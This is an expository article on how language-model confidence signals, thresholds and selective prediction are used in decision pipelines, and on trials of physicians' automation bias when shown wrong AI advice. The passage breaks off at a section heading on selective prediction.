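# How uncertainty estimates from language models are used in deployed decision pipelines

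## What the uncertainty estimates are and how a threshold turns them into a decision

A large language model's wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. Organisations that use these models, whether to advise clinicians or to sort documents for a lawsuit, therefore look for some sign of which outputs to distrust. An uncertainty estimate is any signal of how likely an output is to be wrong. It can be a number, a label, a hedge in words or a refusal. A confidence score is a numerical uncertainty estimate; a higher score means the output is more likely to be correct.

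A decision pipeline runs from an incoming case, through the model's output, to the action that a person or program takes. A threshold is the cut-off on a score that determines what happens to the case. The system might release the answer if the score is above the threshold, and abstain (give no answer) or escalate (send the case to a person for decision or review) if it is below. This arrangement is older than language models. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, trace it to Chow's work of 1957 and 1970 on optical character recognition, the machine reading of printed text.

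### Where the signals come from

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and the software picks one. Providers that release these probabilities give them as logarithms ("logprobs"), so a token with a probability of 0.9 has a log probability of about −0.105. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) calculated an uncertainty score for each word by averaging the log probabilities of its tokens, taking the exponential of the average and subtracting the result from 1. If a word has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0, the exponential is about 0.90 and the word's uncertainty is about 0.10. A whole answer can be scored by the same averaging or by the probability of its least probable token.

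Token probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, which is only loosely related to whether the content is true. A model can split its probability between two phrasings of the same correct fact, or assign a probability near 1 to a common misconception. One alternative is to show the model an answer and ask whether it is correct. Fanconi and van der Schaar do this and compute a score from the probabilities of the tokens YES and NO, P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)), so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 0.75.

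Verbalised confidence is confidence that the model states in its own output, as a number or in words. It is the easiest signal to collect because it requires access only to the text. Villavicencio and colleagues note that language models often remain overconfident when their answers are wrong. The raw scores also cluster near the top of the scale, so Fanconi and van der Schaar spread out that end with a logarithm before using them, which turns 0.95 into 3.0 and 0.99 into 4.6. They also try asking for the rating several times and averaging the results. Developers can also improve the ratings by training the model with scoring rules that reward it when its stated confidence matches its results.

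To measure agreement among repeated samples, a pipeline asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often the answers match. Free-text answers can mean the same thing in different words, so semantic entropy groups them by meaning and then computes −Σ p ln p over the groups, where p is the share of answers in each group. If four of five samples agree, the agreement is 0.8 and the entropy is 0.50. The entropy is 0 if all five agree and 1.61 if all five differ. Repeated sampling multiplies the computation needed for every case, and a model that gives the same wrong answer all five times will appear completely certain.

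A separate model can also grade the answer. In Fanconi and van der Schaar's cascade, a larger model can check a smaller one's output. They reason that reading an answer and emitting a single YES or NO takes far less computation than writing a new answer. The grader can also be a "probe", a small classifier that developers train on a language model's internal activations to predict whether the answer is right. A probe requires labelled examples and access to the inside of the model.

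Ordinal labels rank outputs without giving a probability. A document might be labelled "relevant", "borderline" or "not relevant", or a draft note might be marked green, yellow or red. The label may come from dividing a hidden number into bands or from instructing the model to choose among the words. A pipeline can apply a threshold to these labels, for example by sending everything "borderline" to a person, but the chance of error for each label is unknown until someone counts the errors among the outputs that received it. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, used only two values, training models to choose, before attempting an answer, between solving a problem themselves and delegating it to a stronger system.

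No fixed ranking of these signals has emerged. Yang and colleagues compared several on mathematics problems with the small open model Qwen3-4B, using a measure of decision quality on which 1 is perfect. The least probable token scored 0.76, agreement among five samples 0.78, semantic entropy over five samples 0.75 and their own trained model 0.80. Untrained methods that looked only at the question scored 0.57 at best. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a far wider gap between signals, from tests of three open models on three sets of factual questions. With the same number of answers withheld under each signal, 59% of those withheld using plain log probability were wrong, compared with 85% of those withheld using semantic entropy. Both studies used test questions with known answers, not a working deployment. The best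 choice seems to depend on the task and on details such as how one combines the token probabilities.

### What the leading commercial models expose

Developers who buy access to a leading commercial model cannot get several of these signals, and the trend is towards less access. OpenAI's API can return the log probabilities of each output token and of likely alternatives (*Create a model response*), but this option conflicts with reasoning, the working that current models do before they answer. As of late November 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove the option unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the guide, do not.

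Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets developers call Claude models through OpenAI's software library. A request for log probabilities through this layer returns an empty field and no error, so a pipeline moved from OpenAI could lose its confidence score without anyone noticing. Each call returns exactly one answer. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of tokens, and Claude 4.7 and later models reject any value below 1.

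Google began offering token log probabilities for its Gemini models in July 2025 and withdrew them from newer models within about a year. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) introduced the feature on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, and recommended it for building more reliable applications. In 2026 a developer reported in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro returned an error message saying the feature was not supported. In August 2026 J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. The reply was that the feature was working as intended and that the 3.X models no longer return log probabilities. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but since September Google has limited the 2.5 models to customers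 who had actively used them before, according to its changelog (Google, 2026). The forum exchange predates Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released on 13 October. Google also deprecated temperature and the other sampling controls in July.

For the strongest of these models, a developer can use only verbalised confidence, repeated calls whose randomness the developer can hardly adjust, and a separate grader, which may be an open model that still reveals its token probabilities. This limits how far the research applies. Zhang, Yang, Fanconi and their co-authors all ran their experiments on open models, whose probabilities and activations anyone can read, and some of the signals that did best there are unavailable to a hospital or law firm using GPT-6 Astra.

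### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can have good calibration without good discrimination, and vice versa. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. For example, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

Calibration and discrimination are separate properties of confidence scores. If a system gets 80 of 100 answers right and assigns 80% confidence to every answer, its scores are perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination, so they give no reason to check one answer before another. If another system assigns 99% to each of the 80 right answers and 95% to each of the 20 wrong ones, a threshold of 97% would catch every error, but the scores are badly calibrated because none of the answers given 95% confidence are right. A common measure of discrimination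 is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 0.5 for the first system and 1 for the second.

Poor calibration is usually easier to repair than poor discrimination. A developer collects a few cases with known answers, observes how often the model is right at each level of the raw score, and fits a curve from raw score to observed accuracy. Fanconi and van der Schaar do this with 100 cases and a logistic regression. If the curve only rises, the cases stay in the same order and discrimination does not change. No curve can help the system that gives 80% to everything separate right answers from wrong ones. The repair holds only for cases like those in the sample, so it can fail under distribution shift, when the cases a system handles in use differ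 from those on which it was tuned or tested. The statistical guarantees that some methods attach to a threshold have the same limit.

Real models can also be right about how many problems they can solve without being good at telling which ones. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, a Qwen3-4B model trained on explanations from a stronger model chose to solve 82.4% of mathematics problems itself. It could solve 81.8%, counting a problem as solvable if the model succeeded at least once in five attempts. Yet only 79.0% of its choices were correct. Attempting every problem would have been the correct choice for 81.8% of them, so by this measure the model's self-assessment was slightly worse than none. Reinforcement learning that rewarded each correct choice raised the share of correct choices to 87.8%.

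### Coverage and selective risk

Selective prediction means showing or using only outputs whose confidence passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases in which the output passes, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases.

The share of questions a model answers and its accuracy on those questions mean little separately. Zhang and colleagues compare a model that answers 5% of questions, with 99% of those answers right, to one that answers 80%, with 90% right. Out of all questions, the first model answers 4.95% correctly and 0.05% incorrectly, while the second answers 72% correctly and 8% incorrectly. A developer could advertise either as the better system. The second model might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions where its confidence was highest, so the comparison doesn't show which model's confidence better separates its right answers from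 its wrong ones. A lower share of wrong answers doesn't show this either, because even withholding answers at random reduces that share.

A risk–coverage curve shows coverage and selective risk at every threshold. To draw it, one sorts the cases by confidence, starts with a threshold so high that almost none pass, and lowers it step by step. Each step adds cases and gives a new point on the curve. The curve ends at full coverage, where selective risk equals the model's ordinary error rate.

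Suppose a model gets 850 of 1,000 cases right, so the curve ends at a risk of 15% at full coverage. If the system answers 600 cases on its own at some threshold and gets 18 of them wrong, coverage is 60% and selective risk is 3%. If the score could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the curve would be flat at 15%, because any selection of cases would contain the same proportion of errors. A perfect score would keep the risk at zero up to 85% coverage, after which only wrong answers would be left to add. Zhang and colleagues summarise the curve by the area under it; a smaller area is better.

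They also derive an identity that shows what the threshold contributes. When the threshold only filters the answers and leaves them unchanged, it reduces to

selective risk = r₀/c − ((1 − c)/c) × g

where r₀ is the error rate without abstention, c is coverage, and g is the share of withheld answers that were wrong. In the invented set the system withholds 400 cases with 132 errors among them, so g is 0.33 and the risk is 0.15/0.6 − (0.4/0.6) × 0.33 = 0.25 − 0.22 = 0.03. Had the score been useless, g would have been 0.15 and the risk would have stayed at 0.15.

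Developers can instead train the model itself to abstain. TruthRL does this by giving the model a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The trained model has a single fixed level of risk and coverage, and Zhang and colleagues found that retraining it with different rewards for abstaining barely changed its coverage. When they trained a model for accuracy alone and applied an external threshold, its mean selective risk was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's at the same coverage, and its risk was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. This advantage is modest, and the adjustable threshold is more useful to deployers because it lets a pharmacy and a search engine run the same model at different levels of caution.

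### Where to put the threshold

The curve shows what each threshold would achieve and leaves open which to choose. That depends on what errors and reviews cost, and Chow's rule, from the 1970 paper, settles it in a line of algebra. Let E be the cost of a wrong answer that goes out and R the cost of a review, and assume for the moment that the reviewer always gets the case right. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is correct. Releasing the answer costs (1 − p) × E on average. Sending it to review costs R in every case. Releasing it is therefore no dearer than review when

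(1 − p) × E ≤ R, that is, when p ≥ 1 − R/E.

If a review costs 5 and an error costs 100, the threshold for releasing an answer without review is 1 − 5/100 = 0.95. Releasing an answer with a 97% chance of being right costs 3 on average, which is less than the review. Releasing one with a 90% chance costs 10 on average, twice as much as the review. If an error costs 1,000 instead, the threshold rises to 0.995. If a review costs half as much as an error, the threshold is 0.5.

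Fanconi and van der Schaar use the same calculation but include computing cost. Their system minimises the sum of the probability of an unflagged error, the expected computing cost multiplied by one weight, and the probability of abstaining multiplied by another. If computing cost is ignored, the weight on abstention is R/E, and setting it to 0.05 gives the same threshold of 0.95.

The p in the rule is a probability, so the scores used for it must be calibrated. At a threshold of 0.95, the system above that gave 95% to all its wrong answers would release every one of them. If a score ranks answers well but is uncalibrated, the deployer has to recalibrate it or choose the threshold from the risk–coverage curve on cases with known answers. Someone also has to set E and R, and the values may depend on who sets them when errors harm patients and reviews burden the clinic.

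### What reviewers do to the total

Chow's algebra assumes that the reviewer never makes mistakes, which is not true in most workplaces. In the invented set, the system releases 600 answers, 18 of them wrong, and sends 400 cases to people. The model's own answers to those 400 cases contain 132 errors, so it is right on 67% of them.

If the reviewers judge each case independently and err on 10% of the 400, they make 40 errors, and the pipeline makes 18 + 40 = 58. If they instead read the model's answers, accept half of the wrong ones, correct the rest, and leave every right answer unchanged, they let 66 errors through, and the pipeline makes 18 + 66 = 84. The table includes the costs, at 5 for each review and 100 for each error.

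| Arrangement | Errors in 1,000 cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers everything | 150 | 15,000 |
| The model answers 600, infallible reviewers take 400 | 18 | 3,800 |
| The model answers 600, independent reviewers err on 10% of 400 | 58 | 7,800 |
| The model answers 600, reviewers accept half of its wrong answers | 84 | 10,400 |

Both arrangements with fallible reviewers still produce fewer errors than the model alone. They also produce fewer than the 100 errors that reviewers with a 10% error rate would make if they handled all 1,000 cases. The difference between 58 and 84 errors comes entirely from how reviewers treat the model's answer. The deferential reviewers do as well as the independent ones only if they accept no more than 40 of the 132 wrong answers, or about 30%.

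Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice with too little scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. Trials with physicians have tried to measure this tendency. In a given case, it results in overreliance, which means following a system's output when that output is wrong. Both are a serious problem in escalated cases, because the answers escalated by the threshold are the ones that most need checking.

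Reviewer errors also lower the best threshold. If reviewers err independently with probability q, a review costs R + q × E in expectation and the rule becomes p ≥ 1 − R/E − q, which for q = 0.10 gives 0.85. If they instead accept a share a of the model's wrong answers, review prevents only a share 1 − a of the expected loss, and the rule becomes p ≥ 1 − R/((1 − a) × E), which for a = 0.5 gives 0.90. Fewer cases are worth reviewing as a rises, and when reviewers accept everything, review adds cost without preventing any errors. Experiments can easily miss this effect by assuming perfect review. Fanconi and van der Schaar, for example, tested their cascade on sets of science and medical questions and assumed that every case on which the system abstains comes back with the true answer, which is the most favourable arrangement in the table.

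### Three uses of a signal

A signal can enter a pipeline in different places, and its effect on decisions depends heavily on which.

The most familiar use of an uncertainty estimate is to show it to the person making the decision, so that it affects the outcome only through that person's judgement. Villavicencio and colleagues tested this with 192 participants, who each answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared answers from gpt-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. Four of the eight prepared answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty estimate, and the others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on uncertain words. The shading made people agree with the model more often. Scores for each step made people less likely to search the web or open the links provided, as though they took the scores as a substitute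 for checking. Scores for the whole answer or for its steps lowered people's confidence in their own answers without raising agreement. Although the displays changed behaviour, none reliably improved accuracy. The researchers suggest that the difficulty of the questions may explain this, and an experiment with fixed answers also differs from clinical practice.

A designer can also leave every decision to a person and show the model's recommendation only when its confidence score passes the threshold. This protects against overreliance on doubtful recommendations, but not against errors the model makes with high confidence, and it may lead people to put too much trust in the recommendations they do see. A user who knows the rule can also infer from a missing recommendation that the model was unsure.

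The remaining use is to route cases automatically, without anyone having to read the score. In Fanconi and van der Schaar's cascade, a small model answers first, a low confidence score sends the question to a larger model, and a separate measure of uncertainty sends it on to a human expert. The two-valued choice that Yang and colleagues trained similarly routes questions between a model on a local machine and a stronger one in the cloud. Routing changes who or what decides by design. It therefore depends most on the threshold, because an error made with high confidence is released without human review.

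Evaluators can ask three questions about any deployed pipeline, however it uses the signal: whether the signal tracks error, whether it changes decisions, and whether it improves outcomes. They can answer the first by measuring discrimination and selective risk on the cases the system meets in use. For the second, they need to compare people who see the signal with people who do not if it is shown on a screen, or record what reviewers changed if it routes cases to them. For the third, they need to count all the errors that leave the pipeline, including the reviewers', and compare that total with the errors the model or the people would have made alone.

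## Physicians shown wrong advice by a language model

The harm from deferential review depends on how often reviewers accept wrong answers, and several trials with physicians give a rough estimate of that share. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to two groups of 22. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short written patient cases) and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside ordinary reference sources. One group got unmodified recommendations, while the other got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on language models' capabilities, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted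 ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians who got sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who got the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. The physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an adjusted gap of 18.3 points.

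These averages cover all six vignettes, although only three recommendations were wrong. If the sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the loss on the other three cases was about twice as large, at 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the top diagnosis. But the comparison group had good advice on those cases, so part of the gap is the missing benefit of that advice. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether wrong advice left physicians worse off than no advice. It also can't show whether the course helped, because everyone took it, but a large gap remained even with the course.

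### Right answers abandoned for wrong ones

To test whether advice leads physicians to abandon correct answers, researchers have to record what the physicians would have answered without it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. The physicians answered each of 16 questions alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a system built on the open model Llama-4 Scout. CORA searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The physicians rated whether each citation supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

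Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had started with the right answer and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer 35% of the time. That is somewhat better than the reviewers in the earlier arithmetic, who accepted half of the model's wrong answers, but the 35% covers only cases where the physician already had the right answer. When physicians were wrong and CORA was right, they rejected its advice 36% of the time.

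Physicians who saw no support in the citations for CORA's wrong answer kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 decisions, while those who thought at least one citation supported the wrong answer did so in only 8 of 23. Physicians were not randomised to these groups. They judged for themselves what counted as support, and a physician already half persuaded may have read the source generously. The number of decisions is also small.

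Relying on the citations was still a reasonable policy. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting citation and on 65.8% of the others. The physicians were in effect using citations as an uncertainty estimate, and it did help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The harm came from the minority of cases where the estimate was misleading, which will sometimes happen even with a signal good enough to trust.

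### The format and order of advice

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases that included scans. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work unaided or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Any errors in the output were made by GPT-4, not inserted by the researchers. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked unaided. The gains from the plain diagnosis (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) were small enough to be due to chance.

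The formats differed most when GPT-4 was wrong. Radiologists gave the model's wrong diagnosis in 30% of these cases when they saw its reasoning, and in 25% to 31% when they saw the plain diagnosis. When they saw the list of five diagnoses, they gave its wrong top entry in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was correct. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop looking for other diagnoses.

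The format of the advice probably matters, but it is unclear by how much. GPT-4 was wrong on four of the 20 cases when asked for step-by-step reasoning, five when asked for a plain diagnosis, and seven when judged by the top diagnosis in its list. The groups therefore saw wrong advice on different cases, and the seven cases with a wrong top diagnosis may have been harder. Radiologists who would have made the same mistake alone also count as having followed the model. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of showing the reasoning disappeared, although this also removed the cases in which the choice of format could matter most. The advantage remained in a regression that adjusted for whether the advice was correct.

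The order in which people and the model give their opinions might matter too. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this with 70 US clinicians and a version of GPT-4 they prompted to act as a diagnostic partner. Twenty-seven clinicians saw the AI's opinion before forming their own, and the other 43 wrote down their answers first. The AI-first group scored 85%. The AI-second group scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion and 82% after. The difference between 85% and 82% could be chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group did 8.9% better.

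Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's advice, so their trial doesn't directly measure the effect of wrong advice. The closest evidence comes from the clinicians in the AI-second group. When they revised their answers, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The clinician's answers also influenced the model, even though the researchers had instructed it to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, and 3% of the time when the AI did. Agreement from a model that has read the clinician's opinion is therefore weak evidence that the opinion is right. A pipeline that used such agreement as a measure of confidence would overestimate how likely the diagnosis is to be correct, probably most when the clinician was wrong.

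### Older evidence from medical imaging

In the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had simulated them without a language model. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were correct about 82% and 46% of the time, respectively.

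This 60-point fall is much larger than any in the trials with language models. It is inflated because, as in the Pakistani trial, the baseline is performance with correct advice rather than unaided work. The task may also explain some of the difference. A physician diagnosing a written case can check advice against the history and test results, but a reader choosing between neighbouring grades on a scale has little evidence for rejecting a confident suggestion.

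A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), did include an unaided baseline. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without an AI that marked suspected aneurysms, which was again not a language model. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it.

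An AI's missed findings can mislead readers of medical images as much as its false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. They also looked at the cancer less often and for less time. Some of the harm may therefore occur before readers weigh the advice, because they search less carefully once a system has found nothing.

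### A hospital trial with no sign of copying

None of these studies took place during patient care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that did, with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists in two busy hospitals in western China. Two-thirds of the patients talked to PreA, a chatbot built on a small OpenAI model, before their appointment. PreA asked about their symptoms and wrote the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. For the other patients, specialists got a report with only age and sex. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes after an unassisted PreA session and 4.41 minutes without PreA.

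Tao and colleagues checked the specialists' notes for automation bias. They trained a classifier on part of a random sample of 876 notes to distinguish notes written after a PreA report from notes written without one. On the rest of the sample, it did little better than guessing. The two groups of notes also didn't differ detectably in their numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments. The researchers call this compelling evidence that the specialists didn't directly adopt the chatbot's content.

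The result is evidence against wholesale copying, but much weaker evidence about whether specialists deferred to wrong advice. The classifier would not detect a specialist who accepted a mistaken diagnosis and wrote it up in the usual style, especially if this happened in only a few cases. Tao and colleagues had also made copying difficult by having specialists read the report on the patient's phone before the consultation.

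Other results from the trial suggest that the reports did influence the specialists. Of the 111 specialists, 72 found PreA useful for their decisions, and 63 of those valued its preliminary diagnoses. The diagnoses in PreA's reports agreed with the specialists' notes in 67% of the sampled cases and clashed in no more than 6%; in the remaining cases the specialist had written nothing to compare. Agreement would be high if PreA was usually right, but also if specialists deferred to it. Telling these explanations apart would require identifying PreA's errors independently and checking how the specialists responded to them, which the researchers did not do.

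### Why clinics and vignettes may differ

The most obvious difference is how often the advice is wrong. Half of the recommendations in the Pakistani trial's flawed set contained errors, and no hospital would keep a tool with that error rate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of an image model, not a language model, in which the displayed prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%).

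A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that physicians alone are right in 70% of cases and that the model's errors fall equally on easy and hard ones. Suppose also that physicians respond as they did to CORA, adopting right advice 64% of the time when they are wrong and giving up a right answer 35% of the time when the advice is wrong. If half the advice is wrong, accuracy changes by

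0.5 × 0.30 × 0.64 − 0.5 × 0.70 × 0.35 ≈ −0.03,

a loss of about 3 percentage points. If a tenth of it is wrong, the same physicians gain about 15 points. The break-even point is an error rate of about 44%. Physicians can therefore be quite susceptible to wrong advice and still do better with a good model than without one.

Breast screening seems to support this. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a Swedish randomised trial with 105,934 participants. Readers supported by AI (again not a language model) found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common. The readers may well have shown the kind of automation bias that Dratsch and colleagues measured, but it didn't cancel the benefit.

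The calculation assumes that physicians remain equally susceptible to wrong advice as errors become rarer, which may not be true. People who have seen a tool be right hundreds of times have less reason to keep checking it, so they might miss a larger share of the remaining errors. A one-hour experiment is too short to measure this effect.

The effect of stakes is harder to predict. A wrong answer to a vignette harms nobody, which could make participants careless. In a clinic, fear of harm or blame could make physicians check more or make them reluctant to overrule a system. Vignettes also supply all the information at the start, as Everett and colleagues acknowledge, so participants can't ask another question or order a test as they could with a real patient.

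Physicians in the Pakistani trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, while the Chinese specialists spent about 15 seconds on each PreA report and three minutes with each patient. Having so little time could have led the specialists to accept whatever the report suggested, or they could have barely absorbed it.

The visibility of the advice may matter as much. In most of the experiments, the advice stayed available while the physician composed an answer, and in the mammography experiment it took the same form as the required answer. PreA's report was on someone else's phone, and the specialist talked with the patient before writing anything. This arrangement might be an easy way to protect against automation bias, but no group in the trial saw the report on the specialist's own screen, so the trial can't show that the phone made the difference.

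### Which studies showed a confidence signal

Only one of these trials, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), gave physicians a confidence score for each recommendation. It followed up the 2025 trial with 72 physicians who had also had AI training. The table lists it with the others.

| Study | Source of the advice | How much was wrong | Signal of confidence |
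|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues (2025) | ChatGPT-4o, with planted errors | 3 of 6 cases | None |
| Chanda and colleagues | Llama-4 Scout with retrieval | About 1 in 8 questions | None, but citations served as one |
| Spitzer and colleagues | GPT-4 | 4 to 7 of 20 cases | Rank order, in the list group only |
| Everett and colleagues | GPT-4 with a custom prompt | No planted errors | Rank order |
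| Tao and colleagues | PreA chatbot | Not measured | None |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Simulated by the researchers | Set by the researchers | None |
| Qazi and colleagues (2026) | ChatGPT-5.1, with planted errors | 3 of 6 cases | Accuracy rating and traffic light |

The studies that gave physicians no uncertainty signal measure the harm such a signal would need to prevent, which also puts an upper limit on its benefit. In the 2025 trial, even a perfect warning could only have flagged the three bad recommendations, not replaced them with good ones, so it would probably have recovered less than the full 14 points. Systems that withhold doubtful advice have the same limit. These studies can't show whether physicians would heed a warning, although the dermatologists' response to citations suggests that they would heed some kind of cue. Everett and colleagues recommend that future systems share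 well-calibrated confidence estimates. *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, a news item from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that Dratsch proposed showing the probability of each output.

In the 2026 trial, both groups saw ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six vignettes, with deliberate, clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of them. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured light. This rating averaged the ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

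The trial by Qazi and colleagues is the most direct evidence so far that an uncertainty estimate can reduce the damage from wrong advice to physicians. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, by contrast, scores derived from token probabilities did not reliably improve accuracy. The source of the score may explain the difference. Qazi and colleagues inserted the errors themselves, and other models had a good chance of spotting them. Other models may share a mistake that ChatGPT makes unprompted, in which case the light would be green despite the error. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the case-by-case rating together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

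### Automation bias in European and American rules

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias, and can disregard or override that output. It doesn't require a confidence score. AI in medical devices that need third-party approval counts as high-risk. The Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, but under its original text these duties will apply to such devices only from 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028.

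In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The exemption requires, among other things, that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation and need not rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets this test in non-binding guidance. In the September 2022 version, the FDA warned that automation bias is more likely when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options, and when clinicians have little time. In January 2026 it replaced that version with one that is more lenient towards single recommendations where only one option is clinically appropriate.

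The trials raise doubts about each of these safeguards. The physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about the limits of language models, more training than most hospitals could provide, and the flawed recommendations still lowered their scores. Spitzer's radiologists followed wrong advice more often when it came as a list than when it came as a single diagnosis, the opposite of the assumption in the FDA's 2022 guidance. CORA's citations let physicians review the basis for every answer. In 23 decisions, physicians who had initially been right reviewed the basis for a wrong answer and judged it to be supported. They gave up the right answer in 15 of those decisions.

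## Clinical systems that withhold low-confidence advice

Withholding low-confidence advice, rather than showing it with a warning, should prevent much of the overreliance that physicians showed when a language model gave them wrong advice. How well this works depends on which recommendations the system withholds and how clinicians react when it does. Researchers have mostly studied which recommendations to withhold, and have usually assumed that clinicians who know the system abstained decide exactly as they would without AI.

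### An experiment with hidden predictions

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in the United States, nearly all of whom worked in hospital medicine. The clinicians read short accounts of real patients with acute respiratory failure. Its common causes include pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have any combination of these or none. The clinicians estimated how likely each of the three conditions was and decided whether to give its standard treatment (antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure, steroids for COPD). At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to establish the correct diagnoses.

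The AI, which was not a language model, combined a chest X-ray classifier with a second model that used other clinical data, such as laboratory results and vital signs. It scored each of the three conditions from 0 to 100, and a score above 50 meant the condition was likely.

Each clinician worked through nine cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the AI's predictions and 134 to use a version that withheld some of them. This version withheld at least one prediction in three of the six cases, and showed the message "the model defers to you" in place of each withheld score. Scores for the patient's other conditions usually stayed visible.

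Jabbour and colleagues used the correct diagnoses, rather than a real abstention method, to choose which 28 of the AI's 135 predictions to withhold. They deliberately withheld a few correct predictions, since no real method would be perfect. The AI's accuracy was 10% on the withheld predictions and 91% on the other 107, compared with about 74% overall. Coverage was therefore 79% and selective risk about 9%. A deployed system doesn't know the correct diagnoses and has to rely on a confidence score, so it would withhold more correct predictions and show more wrong ones. The experiment isolates how clinicians react to an abstention, but its accuracy figures are probably close to the best that withholding could achieve with this AI.

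### Fewer unnecessary treatments, but not fewer omissions

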